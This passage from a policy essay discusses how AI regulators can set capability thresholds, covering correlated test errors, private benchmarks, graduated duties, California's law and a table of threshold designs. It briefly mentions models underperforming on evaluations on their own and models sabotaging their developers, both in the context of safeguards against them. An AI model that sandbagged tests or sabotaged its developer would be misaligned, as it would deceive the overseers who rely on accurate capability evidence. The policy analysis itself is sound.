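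Errors in AI tests are rarely independent. Suppose testers elicit so little ability from 5% of dangerous models that all three tests miss them, and that the remaining errors are independent. Each test still misses 20% overall, but the combined rule now misses 5.4%, almost seven times as many as before. Adding a fourth or fifth test would barely help. A regulator gets more from measures that fail for different reasons, such as an automated test, a trial with human novices and the company's spending.

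*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government track AI capability with a combined measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably including some private benchmarks to make it harder to game. An average of several measures is less noisy than a single test and produces fewer false alarms, but it can hide one unusual strength, such as Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws. A law aimed at a specific danger should therefore have a separate trigger for the relevant ability as well as any threshold on the index.

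Private questions protect against contamination but not saturation, so testers also have to keep adding harder ones. Changing a test can accidentally shift the threshold if the new version is easier or harder. The GSM1k study checked for this by giving people problems from both the old and new tests, and a regulator could do the same or keep some of the same questions in every version.

Requiring several tests also makes deliberate underperformance harder, because a developer has to keep its model's scores below every threshold. OpenAI's framework also covers cases where a model underperforms on its own, and calls for either better elicitation or a conservative upper bound on the model's true score. Running several tests is expensive, and a small regulator might do better to maintain two good ones than five that quickly go out of date.

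### Duties that rise gradually

When all the duties start at one threshold, a tiny error can determine whether none or all of them apply. Legislators can instead spread the duties over several thresholds, requiring a short report at the lowest and strict security at the highest.

Splitting one threshold into several makes each mistake smaller but does not reduce the average error. Suppose the full duties cost 12 units, and measurement errors put 16% of models on the wrong side of a single threshold. Those models face duties that cost 12 units too much or too little, so the average error across all models is 1.92 units. If the law instead has two thresholds an order of magnitude apart, each adding 6 units, about 16% of models are on the wrong side of each. About 32% of models then face an error of 6 units, and the average is still 1.92.

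Gradual duties reduce total harm only if one large mistake is worse than two half-sized ones. That seems likely for a small company that could afford modest compliance costs but not the full amount. It is also likely for a dangerous model if the first few safeguards prevent most of the harm. If harm grows with the square of the mistake's size, splitting the duties equally between two thresholds cuts the harm in half.

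Graduated requirements may also improve developers' behaviour. When crossing a threshold adds only a little work, a developer gains less by stopping just below it and has less reason to avoid declaring that a model has a new ability. Anthropic's policy takes this approach to the risk that a model sabotages its developer. The safety case can start "relatively simple" while the risk is merely plausible, and should add monitoring and other evidence as the risk gets harder to rule out.

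California requires developers of frontier models to publish a basic transparency report, and large developers must also publish a fuller safety framework (MultiState, 2025). Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But revenue determines which developers count as large, so a model that becomes more dangerous does not bring heavier duties unless its developer also earns more.

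Lifland and colleagues propose duties that could vary more smoothly. Companies would have to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving outside customers and to openly published safety work (70% and 25% in one example). The government would adjust these shares as it measured AI capabilities. An error of one or two index points could then change a company's obligations by a few percentage points instead of switching them on or off.

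Some safeguards can't be divided this way, because a thief needs to steal a model only once. More levels also mean more definitions to dispute and more cases for a regulator to check. The least demanding duties avoid most of this problem, since nearly every developer can write a short report. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that evidence from early reports also helps policymakers decide when to do more, since acting too soon can entrench ineffective rules and waiting can leave society exposed.

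### Matching designs to errors

The table lists the three kinds of moving threshold separately, because they correct different errors.

| Design | Errors it reduces | Errors it leaves or adds | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage testing | false positives from compute; false negatives if the compute threshold is low | adds the tests' own misses; compute threshold still drifts | OpenAI's framework, with automated tests as the first stage |
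| Safety margin or early warning | false negatives from noisy tests and from progress between tests | adds false positives; too small if progress speeds up | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, EU Code of Practice |
| Contestable presumption with designation | false positives and false negatives that better evidence reveals | models the regulator never hears about; selective evidence | EU AI Act |
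| Threshold relative to the largest run | drift, when the target is the most advanced models | adds false negatives for a fixed danger; depends on secret compute totals | proposal |
| Threshold indexed to algorithmic progress | drift, when the target is a fixed danger | error in the assumed rate of progress | proposal |
| Scheduled review | drift, each time the threshold changes | drift between reviews and during legislative delays | California |
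| Company-based rule | errors in counting compute; risks from a company's combined systems | capable models from small or low-spending developers | California's revenue test |
| Several measures, any one sufficient | false negatives from one faulty or manipulated test | adds false positives; failures that all tests share | proposal |
| Private or refreshed tests | false positives from contamination | saturation, weak elicitation and sampling error | some benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench Pro |
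| Gradual duties | large mistakes from small errors; incentive to stay just below a threshold | average error stays the same; more thresholds to police | California's two levels, OpenAI's High and Critical levels |
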